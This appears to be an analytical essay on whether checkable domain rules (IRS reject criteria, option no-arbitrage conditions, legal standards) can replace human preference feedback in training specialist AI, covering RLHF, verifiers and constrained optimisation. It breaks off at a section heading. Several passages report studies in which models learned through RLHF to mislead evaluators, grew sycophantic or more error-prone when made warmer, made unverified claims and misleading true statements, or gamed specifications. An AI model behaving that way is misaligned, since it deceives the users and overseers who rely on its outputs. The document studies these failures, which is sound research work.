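# Can Formal Domain Rules Replace Human Feedback as the Alignment Target for Specialist AI?

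## What it would mean to replace human feedback with formal rules

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as the people responsible for it intend. The alignment target is what developers train the system to conform to and judge it against. For chatbots and other general-purpose systems, the target is usually people's preferences. Developers collect people's judgements about which outputs are better, then train the system to produce more outputs like those. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this the dominant practice in the field. Specialist AI systems, such as option pricers, tax preparers and driving systems, work in fields that already have explicit rules. Finance has conditions that rule out free profits, tax has statutes and filing instructions, and road vehicles have engineering standards. Many of these rules are exact enough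 for a computer program to check, so a developer could in principle train a specialist system to satisfy them instead of using human feedback.

Suppose a US taxpayer gives a tax-preparation system her wage statements to complete her federal return. We could judge the result by having the system produce two returns and asking people, perhaps accountants, which they prefer, or by running a program that checks whether the return breaks a rule. Tax authorities already run such programs on a huge scale. In the US, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had received about 51.5 million individual returns by 28 February 2026, 99 percent of them electronically, according to TIGTA (2026), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The IRS gives software developers a set of "business rules" for electronic returns, which it also labels "reject criteria". Under one rule in an older edition,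 the amount a taxpayer has overpaid must equal the sum of her refund, whatever she puts towards estimated tax, and any estimated-tax penalty. A return with an overpayment of $1,200, a refund of $900 and $300 carried forward passes. If the refund is changed to $950, the program rejects the return. A help page for tax software, Thomson Reuters' *F1040-034-08 e-file error*, quotes another rule, under which the tax withheld must match the total on the attached forms to within $5.

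### Training on people's comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of preference-based training, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model already trained to predict text and imitate answers written by people. They have it produce several answers to the same request and ask people to compare them two at a time. In one example from a public dataset, the question was who the president of South Africa is. The rater preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source over one that named Jacob Zuma. A large part of the method's appeal is that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

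The developers then turn the comparisons into numbers. They train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, on the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent and a gap of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the formula's predictions. A score of 4.2 for a tax return therefore means nothing by itself, and no point on the scale separates acceptable returns from unacceptable ones.

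In the last stage the developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn high scores, less a penalty for drifting from where it started. They maximise

expected r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an answer, π is the new model's probability distribution over answers, π_ref is the starting model's, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has moved from the second, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The exact solution has a simple form. Each answer keeps its starting probability multiplied by e^(r(y)/β), and the results are then rescaled to add up to one. With β at 1, an extra point of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals; with β at 0.5, about 7.4 times. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it rests on the same two formulas.

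Developers need the penalty because the reward model only estimates what people prefer. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that training on an estimate instead of true preferences causes a shortfall that grows exponentially with the size of the estimate's errors and with 1/β, so the reward model's mistakes shape the result more as developers push harder for score.

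Tan and colleagues observe that raters usually judge whether an output meets a criterion such as helpfulness, harmlessness or truthfulness, rather than state their own tastes, and that their choices serve as evidence about that criterion. Similarly, an accountant comparing two tax returns will mostly prefer the one she thinks follows the tax rules. For specialist AI, then, much of the dispute is over whether to infer a standard from experts' comparisons or to write it down and check outputs against it directly.

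### Rules as yes-or-no tests

A domain axiom is an explicit rule of a field, written precisely enough for a program to check whether an output satisfies it. (Social choice theorists, whose approach *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies to alignment, use "axiom" for conditions on how to combine many people's feedback, which is a separate matter.) The overpayment rule is a domain axiom. So are the no-arbitrage conditions on option prices. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a fixed date. An arbitrage is a set of trades that can make money and cannot lose any. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Solving Derivative-Constrained PDEs* (2026) gives the conditions under which call prices allow no arbitrage:

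−e^(−rτ) ≤ ∂C/∂K ≤ 0,  ∂²C/∂K² ≥ 0,  ∂C/∂τ ≥ 0

Here C is the price of the call, K the strike, τ the time to expiry and r, in this formula, the interest rate. In words, a call gets cheaper as the strike rises, but by no more than the present value of the increase. Its price is convex in the strike, and more time never makes it cheaper.

Suppose a pricer quotes calls on one share, with one expiry date, at strikes of $90, $100 and $110, for $14, $9 and $3. The prices fall as the strike rises, as they should. But the butterfly condition, which restricts the curve's shape, requires the middle price to be no higher than the average of the outer two, $8.50. A trader could buy one call at each outer strike, sell two at the middle strike, collect $1 immediately and owe nothing at expiry, whatever the share price is then. A program can find this error without any information about the share. *Empirical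 Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* (2025) describes such automated tests for a neural network that prices options on the S&P 500 index, with a tolerance of five cents when the test moves the strike.

Together, the formal statements that an output has to meet make up a specification, and the program that checks the output against them is a verifier. The outputs that pass form the permitted set. Picking one of them is the residual choice, which the rules do not determine. If the outer two calls stay at $14 and $3 and interest rates are zero, any price from $4 to $8.50 for the middle call passes the tests on strike, but a trading desk would care a great deal where in that range the quote fell. The overpayment rule likewise allows any split of the $1,200 between a refund now and a credit towards later tax, though the taxpayer may well need the cash.

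Human preferences rank outputs without setting a minimum standard, whereas formal rules set a standard but don't rank the outputs that meet it or those that fail it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes the advantages of using a program to check outputs and assign rewards. The program gives the same score every time, uses almost no resources, and can't be swayed by flattery, which a model can learn to use on a learned scorer. The guide also notes that this method only works for tasks a program can check, which excludes most open-ended helpfulness.

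In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) works out how training distributes probability among valid outputs when the reward is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. In his toy case, the starting model gives three valid outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two invalid outputs share the remaining half. A model earns the maximum reward whether it always produces the first valid output or spreads its outputs over all three in any proportions, so the reward alone does not favour either. A penalty for drifting from the starting model does determine the proportions. As the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the best solution approaches the starting model with its invalid outputs removed, which gives the valid outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same ratios as before.

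Dymetman argues that a real network usually cannot represent this ideal solution exactly, and that weakening the penalty then tends to push the network towards a handful of valid outputs. Either way, which permitted output the user gets depends on the starting model and on accidents of the optimisation, and nobody chose those with her interests in mind.

### Who stands behind the rules

A no-arbitrage inequality, a tax statute and an engineering standard can all become yes-or-no tests, but they differ in what gives them authority and what would justify changing them.

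| Kind of rule | Who has authority over it | What would make it wrong | How people revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical consistency conditions (no-arbitrage inequalities) | No office-holder; anyone competent can check the proof | A mistake in the proof, or an assumption that fails in real markets | They correct the derivation or change the assumptions |
| Enacted law (tax statutes) | Legislatures, agencies and courts | Conflict with higher law, or results the legislature no longer wants, though an unwanted rule binds until someone changes it | Amendments, new regulations, court rulings |
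| Engineering standards (vehicle safety standards) | Standards committees, and regulators who adopt their work | Products that meet the standard and still fail | Periodic review and votes of member bodies |

Law is far from mathematics even when a legal rule looks like arithmetic. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) presents one such rule, from US tax law, as a computer function. For 2025, most filers can deduct at most $40,000 of state and local taxes. The cap falls by 30 percent of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000, so at an income of $550,000 it is $25,000. The reason to apply the 30 percent figure is that Congress chose it, not that a theorem shows it is right. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), which treats law as a "lower bound" on AI behaviour and not as the whole of alignment, attributes law's advantages mainly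 to this kind of public legitimacy. Ideally, accountable institutions make legal rules in the open, and they have established ways of balancing interests and adapting old rules to new conditions.

Engineering standards get their authority from expert committees and from use. According to an OECD document, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each standard at least every five years. If the responsible committee has not acted by then, ISO ballots all its members, asking whether their country uses the standard or has adopted it in regulations, and whether the standard is technically sound. A developer's specifications will therefore go out of date at different rates. The butterfly condition will be the same next year, but US tax forms and their instructions change annually.

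### Three different claims

People who propose to replace human feedback with rules may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may provide very little support for the others. The boldest claim is that rules alone are enough, so that once the specification exists, developers train and judge the specialist on it without consulting anyone's preferences about its outputs.

A weaker claim is that rules set a minimum standard and preferences decide among the answers that meet it. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that works this way. For each question, the method ranks eight answers from the model by whether they are correct, then breaks ties using a learned grader's score for the reasoning. Graders of this type generally learn from human preference data, though the one for medical tasks also draws on clinical guidelines. An answer's rank determines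 how strongly training encourages or discourages it. In an illustration with six answers, the one with the highest-scoring reasoning is wrong. Ranking by the grader's score alone would encourage that answer as strongly as possible, but the combined ranking mildly discourages it.

On multiple-choice medical questions, a small model trained this way averaged 65.2 percent correct, compared with 62.7 percent when training used correctness without the learned score. On a second task, judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could have distorted its results, the combined method reached 59.5 percent, correctness alone 57.7 percent and the learned score alone 54.7 percent. These results are encouraging for the floor claim, but the support is fairly thin. The figures measure only how many answers were correct, not whether the learned score chose well among the correct ones, which is the role of preferences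 under that claim. An earlier method that used rules to check individual steps of the assessment did slightly better on the clinical-trial task, at 60.8 percent, though the medical questions had no such steps to check.

Rules can replace human labels in training, but people still write and test the rules. Han and colleagues' tax system, for example, treats every computed cell of a tax form as a separate function. A language model writes each function from the official instructions, and the system runs the result on tax returns that people prepared with an open-source tax package. When a cell's value disagrees with the human-written return, the language model rewrites that cell's function, and the cycle repeats. At no stage does anyone compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. But people wrote the instructions and the returns used for repair, and certified public accountants wrote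 the 51 separate returns in the final test. Those 51 returns come from *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares the most important lines of a return, one by one, with expected values from a tax software company's own test cases. Han and colleagues also checked by hand that their program had extracted the cells correctly.

Rules already in use need the same attention. When TIGTA (2023) reviewed 26 of the IRS's reject rules, it found that 25 were rejecting the right returns. The other had not rejected any returns by early May of that year, so the inspectors could not tell whether it worked. When a rule never rejects a return, every taxpayer may be complying or the rule may be broken, and a person has to check which.

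### The argument for rules alone

The claim that rules alone suffice needs the most support. It depends on five premises, which the following sections test against finance, law, engineering, formal verification and compliance automation:

1. Developers can train a specialist to satisfy the rules (the rules are *trainable*).
2. The rules leave no choice that matters among the permitted outputs (they are *complete*).
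3. It is possible to write the rules formally without losing any of their content (they are *expressible*).
4. Outputs that satisfy the formal rules secure what people wanted the rules for, even when a system optimises hard to satisfy them (they are *correct*).
5. Where the rules conflict with people's preferences, the rules should win (they are *overriding*).

If all five hold, comparisons of outputs have nothing left to contribute.

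The trainable premise matters because a network that fits its data well can still break the rules of the field. *Volatility Surface Reconstruction using Deep Learning under No-Arbitrage Constraints* (2026) reports on neural networks that reconstruct volatility surfaces, which record option prices across strikes and expiry dates in the units traders use. Networks trained without a penalty for arbitrage broke the butterfly no-arbitrage condition at 43 to 45 percent of the points tested, mostly by small amounts. A standard formula with the condition built into its shape almost never broke it, but its errors were 33 to 44 percent larger than those of the best networks.

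Rules can permit more than one output and still be complete, but only if nobody with a stake in the result cares which one is chosen. Tax rules fall short of this in a small way, because they allow any split of an overpayment and the split matters to the taxpayer. It is harder to say how much of a specialist's work is like this.

Han and colleagues' deduction cap shows how a rule can lose content when it is translated into code. A comment in the function gives the relevant income as "modified" adjusted gross income, but the code uses ordinary adjusted gross income as an approximation. The two are identical for most filers but differ for some, such as people who exclude income earned abroad, and a verifier built on that function would pass a wrong return for them. This is a problem of expression, because a faithful translation would fix it.

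Correctness is a separate matter, because a perfectly translated rule can still miss its intent, which is what the people who want it followed are trying to achieve. A tax return that leaves out a cash job can satisfy both the overpayment rule and the withholding rule, since each compares only numbers already on the forms. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies a specification but defeats its intent. *What Broke & Why* notes that when the check is itself the goal, there is no gap between them to exploit. The correctness premise is that the specification as a whole has no such gap.

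The premise that rules should override people's preferences differs from the other four because it is a claim about what ought to happen, which no experiment could establish. Few people would object if an AI tax preparer refused a client's request to hide income. But the premise applies to every conflict, including those where the rule is out of date or the client knows something the rule's drafters did not.

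The premises also differ in how much damage their failure would do. If only completeness fails, the floor claim survives, and preferences can settle what the rules leave open. If the rules are hard to express, or wrong in places, developers may still do without human labels as long as people keep testing and correcting the specification. If training fails to make the model follow the rules, a verifier can reject bad outputs afterwards, as the IRS does with returns. A failure of the overriding premise would do more damage, because the floor claim also assumes that rules override preferences whenever they conflict.

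## The argument for aligning specialist AI to public standards instead of preferences

Several authors have argued that developers should train AI systems to meet standards that people can state and defend in public, rather than to please whoever rates the outputs. This is close to the premise that rules should override preferences. They agree much less about what those standards should be, and most do not mean formal rules that a program can check.

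### Standards that come with a role

Tan and colleagues object that preferences carry very little information. Reward learning borrows its theory of preferences from economics, where a preference is only an ordering of two options. A client may prefer one tax return to another because it is accurate, because it is easier to read or because the refund is bigger, and the ordering is the same in each case. Without knowing the reason, a developer can't tell how the client would judge a different return. They argue that people form preferences from their reasons and values, so a system that learns only the orderings doesn't learn the reasons and values that produced them.

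They also object to the single scale on which a reward model scores outputs, because it assumes that any two options can be compared. Their counterexample is a person choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them, because a free plane ticket would persuade an indifferent person to move but wouldn't settle the choice for her.

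Pooling many people's answers creates another problem. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are poor evidence about what the model should do, even though they are good evidence about what users would enjoy. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto in such a case.

They conclude that AI systems should follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they can only sketch the ideal. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to her and refuses to harm other people on her behalf. Specialist roles are easier because the job involves fewer values. A tax preparer's duties to a client, for example, can be defined without a theory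 of the good life. Legislators, professional bodies and standards committees have also often done much of the negotiating already.

But a role's standards don't have to be formal. A conscientious tax preparer asks about income that the client hasn't mentioned, and no program can tell from the finished return whether he should have asked. Tan and colleagues think formal logics of duty and argument could help AI systems reason about standards. Their most practical proposal, though, is to train assistants on human judgements of how a good assistant behaves, which is close to RLHF with a better question for the raters.

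The best reply to their argument is in their own paper. They accept that a single score works tolerably well in narrow settings without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing mathematics homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Much specialist work is narrow in this sense, so the features that make a specialist's standards easy to state may also make preferences about its work easy to learn. This makes the objection about incomparable values much weaker. The objection about whose judgement counts still holds, because a client might well give top marks to a tax return that hid her income.

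### Why law instead of company policy

Kolt and colleagues build their case on that question of authority. AI companies mostly write the documents that guide their models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, with little public input. They also keep many of the reward models they use in training private. Individual raters have no public mandate either. In a democracy, by contrast, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries. Officials often have to give reasons that others can challenge. In US administrative law, for instance, whether an agency's decision is lawful depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. People who disagree about whether an action is right may still have a recognised way to find out whether it is legal.

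The authors describe three pathways for using law in alignment:

- Developers can use the content of legal rules as the target. A coding agent that builds a website would check licences before it copied anyone's text or pictures.
- Developers can borrow methods of legal interpretation. Suppose a system has a general instruction to "respect privacy", and a user asks it to identify the people behind anonymous social media accounts. The system would look at how similar cases came out and ask what the instruction was for.
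- Developers can copy legal structures for relationships in which one party acts for another. An assistant that handles a user's money would stay within the authority she gave it, avoid conflicts of interest and ask her when her instructions were unclear.

Only the use of legal content as a target resembles replacing human feedback with rules. Even there, someone has to choose the jurisdiction and areas of law, and decide whether to read rules literally or by their purpose and whether compliance should be probable or formally guaranteed. Kolt and colleagues include translating law into code among the technical options, but point out that earlier attempts to computerise law depended on formalising it, whereas language models can work with legal texts as written.

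A statute has public legitimacy because a legislature passed it and courts interpret it, and a developer's translation of it into software doesn't automatically share that legitimacy. When the developer's code for the state and local tax deduction uses ordinary adjusted gross income as an approximation, Congress has not approved that approximation. An agency could adopt an official version of the code, or developers could publish theirs so that others can challenge it, but either would need institutions that mostly don't exist yet.

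The legitimacy argument also varies in strength by field. It is strong for tax but barely applies to the butterfly condition for option prices, which rests on a proof.

Kolt and colleagues call law only a lower bound because it doesn't address many important questions and contains only a small part of what a community values. They also raise objections to their own programme. Legislators wrote most laws for human beings and expected only partial enforcement, so perfect compliance could have results that nobody wanted, as when a driverless car keeps to the speed limit in a medical emergency. AI systems may also come to help write and interpret the laws that are supposed to restrain them. Finally, some laws are unjust, and Kolt and colleagues hold that a well-aligned system would refuse to follow laws that support slavery or genocide. This means that enactment alone can't give a rule authority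 over an AI.

### Literal instructions and legal standards

An earlier argument for law concerns how people communicate their goals to an AI. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagines an AI adviser managing a client's retirement savings. It is told to maximise her expected wealth, so it takes huge risks, because a 1 percent chance of $200 million is worth more on average than a certain $1 million. The designers then change the goal to maximising the probability that she retires with a minimum comfortable amount. Her wealth now grows steadily, but only on paper, because selling the assets would drive their price down to almost nothing. Finally, the client keeps that goal and adds that the adviser must "serve as a fiduciary to me".

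A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, has a legal duty to act in another person's interests. Courts have ruled on many alleged breaches of this duty. Nay argues that a model that has learned from those rulings could infer what a client would object to without a list from her.

The story shows how instructions can fail, but not that adding the duty would fix them, since Nay assumes that the final adviser has learned it. His experiment tested only whether language models could predict how courts had judged people's conduct, and a model that did this well could still manage money badly. The best model then available was right 78 percent of the time.

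Nay's reasoning also counts against formal rules. A program can easily check a 60 mph speed limit, but a driver who obeys it may get a dying passenger to hospital too late. "Drive reasonably" covers the emergency but is harder for a program to check. Even simple limits leave room for judgement. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits, and the programs issued noticeably different numbers and types of tickets from the same driving data. He therefore wants AI systems to learn standards, with courts as the final judges of what a standard requires. The client's ratings would then have less authority, but alignment would still depend on human judgement.

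In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo gives a reason to expect that some judgement will always remain. A judge with a new case starts from the statute or constitution, studies how earlier courts applied it and extends the pattern. Sometimes two extensions fit the earlier decisions equally well, and she has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. A language model also extends patterns from its training data, and several outputs may fit. Caputo sees alignment as getting the model to choose among them according to human values. If he is right, rules and examples can reduce the number of permitted outputs, but choosing among those that remain will still require a source of values.

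The comparison is weaker on obligation. A precedent can bind a judge who disagrees with it, and she has to give reasons that later courts can use. Training data only make some outputs more likely than others. A developer who wanted similar constraints would have to build them separately, for instance by recording decisions and checking later ones against them.

### Keeping human values out of the specification

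A more practical argument comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. A proof doesn't correct a mistaken specification, so the finished system will contain the same mistake. Longer specifications have more places for mistakes, and the work of checking them grows faster than their length because requirements interact. Ten requirements make 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred make 4,950. Human values look like a poor thing to add to a specification because they are very complex and evolution had no reason to make them easy to write in code.

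Engineers can sometimes avoid a complicated specification by proving something about a larger system with a simpler purpose. Suppose a team wants to verify a device whose software is written in C. A proof about the software alone has to include the exact rules of C, which are long and intricate. If the team also verifies the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, the top-level specification only has to describe what the device should do. A mistake in the team's account of C will then either make the larger proof fail or have no effect on the device. Similarly, an AI system could build detailed models of people to help it reach a simpler goal, and the goal that engineers audit would not have to describe people.

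However, a simple goal may leave out what matters. Nay's adviser could provably satisfy a specification as short as "Maximise expected wealth at retirement" while exposing the client to ruin. Verifying a larger system catches mistakes in the inner specifications, but the proof would not reveal that the top-level goal omits the client's need for cash.

Not all formal rules are simple, either. The no-arbitrage conditions for call options fit on one line, so the argument gives some support for using them. US tax law is enormous, and a simplified version would no longer be the law. But unlike a reward model, a tax specification can be read line by line by an auditor to find a mistaken function.

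### What raters get wrong

In several expert fields, people do not reliably prefer the better piece of professional work, which makes these arguments more important in practice. However, few studies follow the whole process from expert ratings to a trained specialist system.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which 64 participants used AI advisers with different personalities. They preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and felt more emotional trust in it, even though it gave worse advice. The sample is small and the researchers did not train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would reward the worse adviser.

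Users have similar trouble with medical advice. In *But it sounded confident*, participants were sceptical of a chatbot's inaccurate advice in some scenarios and largely accepted it in others. In legal writing, polished prose could hide such errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave language models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee found their style and language exceptionally good, but no model produced a consistent, logically sound judgment based on the right provisions, and some cited statutes that do not exist. The examiners caught these mistakes because they knew the law. A lay rater comparing two such judgments would have had little except the prose to base a choice on.

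Training on approval can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a model's answers were correct. On a question-answering task, their error rate rose from 42.9 percent before RLHF to 58.5 percent afterwards, worse than guessing. With a general-purpose reward model instead of one built for the task, it rose from 40.8 to 48.2 percent. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This supports the case for rules, because it suggests that the trouble comes from rewarding apparent correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

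*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in the language that models use. RLHF made evaluators substantially more satisfied, but on a benchmark set in a marketplace it also increased unverified claims by 55.6 percent and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 57.8 percent. The effect depends heavily on the task. On a test of political neutrality, the two measures rose by only about 4 percent each.

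Warmth is another trait that can please users at the expense of accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, reports that Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes have consequences, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they endorsed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user seemed sad. This study did not test RLHF, since it trained the models directly for warmth. But the review also describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which AI models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, and participants still preferred and trusted the assistants that validated them.

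Some of these failures come from people's judgements and some from the reward models that imitate them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured jargon and vague answers more than people did, which better modelling might correct. But the models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, so matching raters' judgements more closely would not remove that bias.

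Developers could hire experts to do the rating. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined what difference that makes, using data that include MultiPref, a set of comparisons by both crowdworkers and screened domain experts. Both groups' labels ranked the AI models in the same order, but the groups disagreed widely about individual answers, which are what a reward model learns from. Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. A developer who used such judges as a cheap substitute for experts would get ratings closer to the crowdworkers'.

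Experts have limits too. On *MedArena* (2026), a site where clinicians compare answers from AI models, they spend a median of 55 seconds on each pair and an average of 2.5 minutes. They often cite depth, detail and clear presentation as reasons for their choices, and the site's creators warn that persuasive wrong answers could be rated too highly.

Experts do not always agree either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), clinically trained raters judged answers meant to give emotional support. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on how much an answer soothed the user but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the user's view, though the lower figure has a wide margin of error. More expertise may not settle this kind of disagreement, and it is hard to see what formal rule would.

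Defenders of human feedback can reasonably answer that developers should ask people to rate only what they can judge. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) took this approach with AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated how understandable, usable and trustworthy the answers were. A developer of tax AI could likewise have accountants check the figures and clients judge the explanation.

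Developers can also change the training itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that RLHF increases sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, when too many of the starting model's high-scoring answers are sycophantic. Suppose 20 percent of a tax system's answers accept a deduction the client has wrongly claimed, and raters' liking for agreement earns those answers one extra point. Under the formula for the ideal RLHF solution, if all else is equal, training raises the share of those answers to 40 percent with β at 1, and to 65 percent with β at 0.5.

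The paper's remedy is to find the model closest to the usual RLHF result that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. In the tax example, this would improve on usual RLHF by keeping the share of answers that accept the bad deduction at 20 percent, but it would not reduce that share further. The developer would also need to know which answers were sycophantic to apply the limit. For a deduction with a clear rule, a program could identify them without asking a rater.

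## How a formal rule is turned into a training signal

A program that detects wrongly claimed tax deductions can also help train a system not to claim them, if developers turn its verdicts into something that changes the network. They can do this in four main ways: by rewarding outputs that pass a check, adding a fixed penalty for breaking the rule, raising the penalty until the network stops breaking it, or building the system so that it cannot break the rule. These methods offer very different guarantees, and the strongest guarantees mostly require simple rules.

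### Rewarding outputs that pass

The most direct method is to run a verifier on each output and reward the ones that pass. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

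Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a tax return, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. If two attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that tax return. A model that passes 1 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92 percent of groups, so a pass-or-fail reward works best on tasks the model can already sometimes do.

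Training makes later outputs more likely to pass the verifier but doesn't guarantee that any of them will. Developers who want more certainty have to keep running the verifier after training and discard the outputs that fail.

### Fixed penalties

A soft constraint puts the rule into the loss, which is the number that training tries to minimise. The developer adds a term for the breach and multiplies it by a fixed coefficient, c. Take the calls at strikes of $90, $100 and $110 again, where the outer prices of $14 and $3 allow a middle price of at most $8.50. Suppose the pricer learns from market quotes, and an out-of-date quote puts the middle call at $9. The loss for a price p could be

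(p − 9)² + c · (p − 8.50)

The price with the lowest loss is 9 − c/2. With c at 0.5, the pricer quotes $8.75, which still breaks the rule. With c at 1, it quotes exactly $8.50. With c at 2, it quotes $8.00, which satisfies the rule but fits the market worse than necessary. The developer can't tell from the formula that 1 is the right value, and a different quote would need a different coefficient.

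Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In one experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54 percent or below, while the six largest pushed it to 75 percent or more. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run.

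For some problems, no coefficient works. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the right answer is π/6, where sin x is 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. But minimising cos x + c · sin x always leads to one end of the range. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit, and if c is above 1, the answer is 0, where cos x is largest. Minimising a weighted sum can reach only some of the possible trade-offs between an objective and a constraint, and here it misses the one the developer wants. There is no guarantee that neural networks avoid this problem.

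Ramirez and colleagues also object that fixed penalties make it easy to relax a rule without anyone noticing. If the IRS raised its tolerance for withheld tax from $5 to $50, any software developer would see the change, but halving a penalty coefficient may relax the rule just as much and look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit matters of degree, such as a mild preference for shorter answers.

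### A multiplier that rises while the rule is broken

Constrained optimisation keeps the limit in the problem and lets training find the coefficient, now called a multiplier and written λ. It usually starts at zero and changes as training goes on:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured value − limit))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier λ rises while the network breaks the rule and falls when the network satisfies it with a margin. In the option example, with η at 1 and the pricer adjusting fully each time, λ goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the price falls from $9 to $8.75, $8.63 and $8.56. λ approaches 1 and the price approaches $8.50, without anyone having to know in advance that 1 is the right coefficient.

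On the 70 percent task, Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 values as step sizes, and 15 of them reached the target. The resulting classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The method added about 5 percent to the computing time. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the network cannot satisfy the rule.

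The main difficulty is that the multiplier may be unstable, repeatedly rising too high and then falling too low. On the cosine problem, the plain version never settles, but a version that damps the swings finds the right answer at every limit tested. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found learned multipliers extremely sensitive to the learning rate in language models, so the wide range of step sizes that works on a small classifier may not carry over to large models. *L3Ms* instead uses a barrier, a term that grows steeply as the model nears the limit and is sharpened gradually during training.

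In language-model training the multiplier fits into the RLHF objective from the first section. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, which for one preference score and one requirement is

expected (r(y) + λ · R(y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r scores what people prefer and R scores how well the answer meets the requirement. R can be another learned model or a simple program, such as one that counts words. This is close to the floor claim written as a training objective, except that the model usually has to meet the requirement only on average.

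### On average, in each training case, or for every input

Averages can hide serious breaches. Suppose a tax system prepares 100 returns, gets the withheld tax right on 99 and is off by $400 on the last. Its average error is $4, which is within a $5 limit, but the IRS would still reject the last return.

Dhillon and colleagues distinguish average constraints, which outputs must satisfy on average, from uniform constraints, which every output must satisfy, and chance constraints, which limit the proportion of outputs that fail. A model that meets a uniform constraint also meets the corresponding average constraint, but meeting the average doesn't guarantee that every output complies. The researchers say uniform constraints are difficult to achieve in practice, and they use average constraints.

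In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) move closer to the uniform standard by giving each training example its own multiplier, which puts more pressure on hard cases and less on easy ones. They tested the method on small models that refused unsafe requests, chose when to use software tools or ranked search results. They measured the average constraint score among the worst 5 percent of test cases, where lower is better. Compared with an average constraint, the method lowered this score from 0.31 to 0.09 on the safety task and from 18 to 9.4 on the tool task. On the ranking task, tightening the average limit or raising a fixed penalty hardly changed the worst cases, and the extra pressure mostly went to examples that were already fine.

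The models had not trained on these cases, which is encouraging, but Hounie and colleagues prove no bound on how often a model trained on a finite sample will break the rule on other inputs. To guarantee compliance on every input, developers have to build the rule into the system.

### Systems that cannot break the rule

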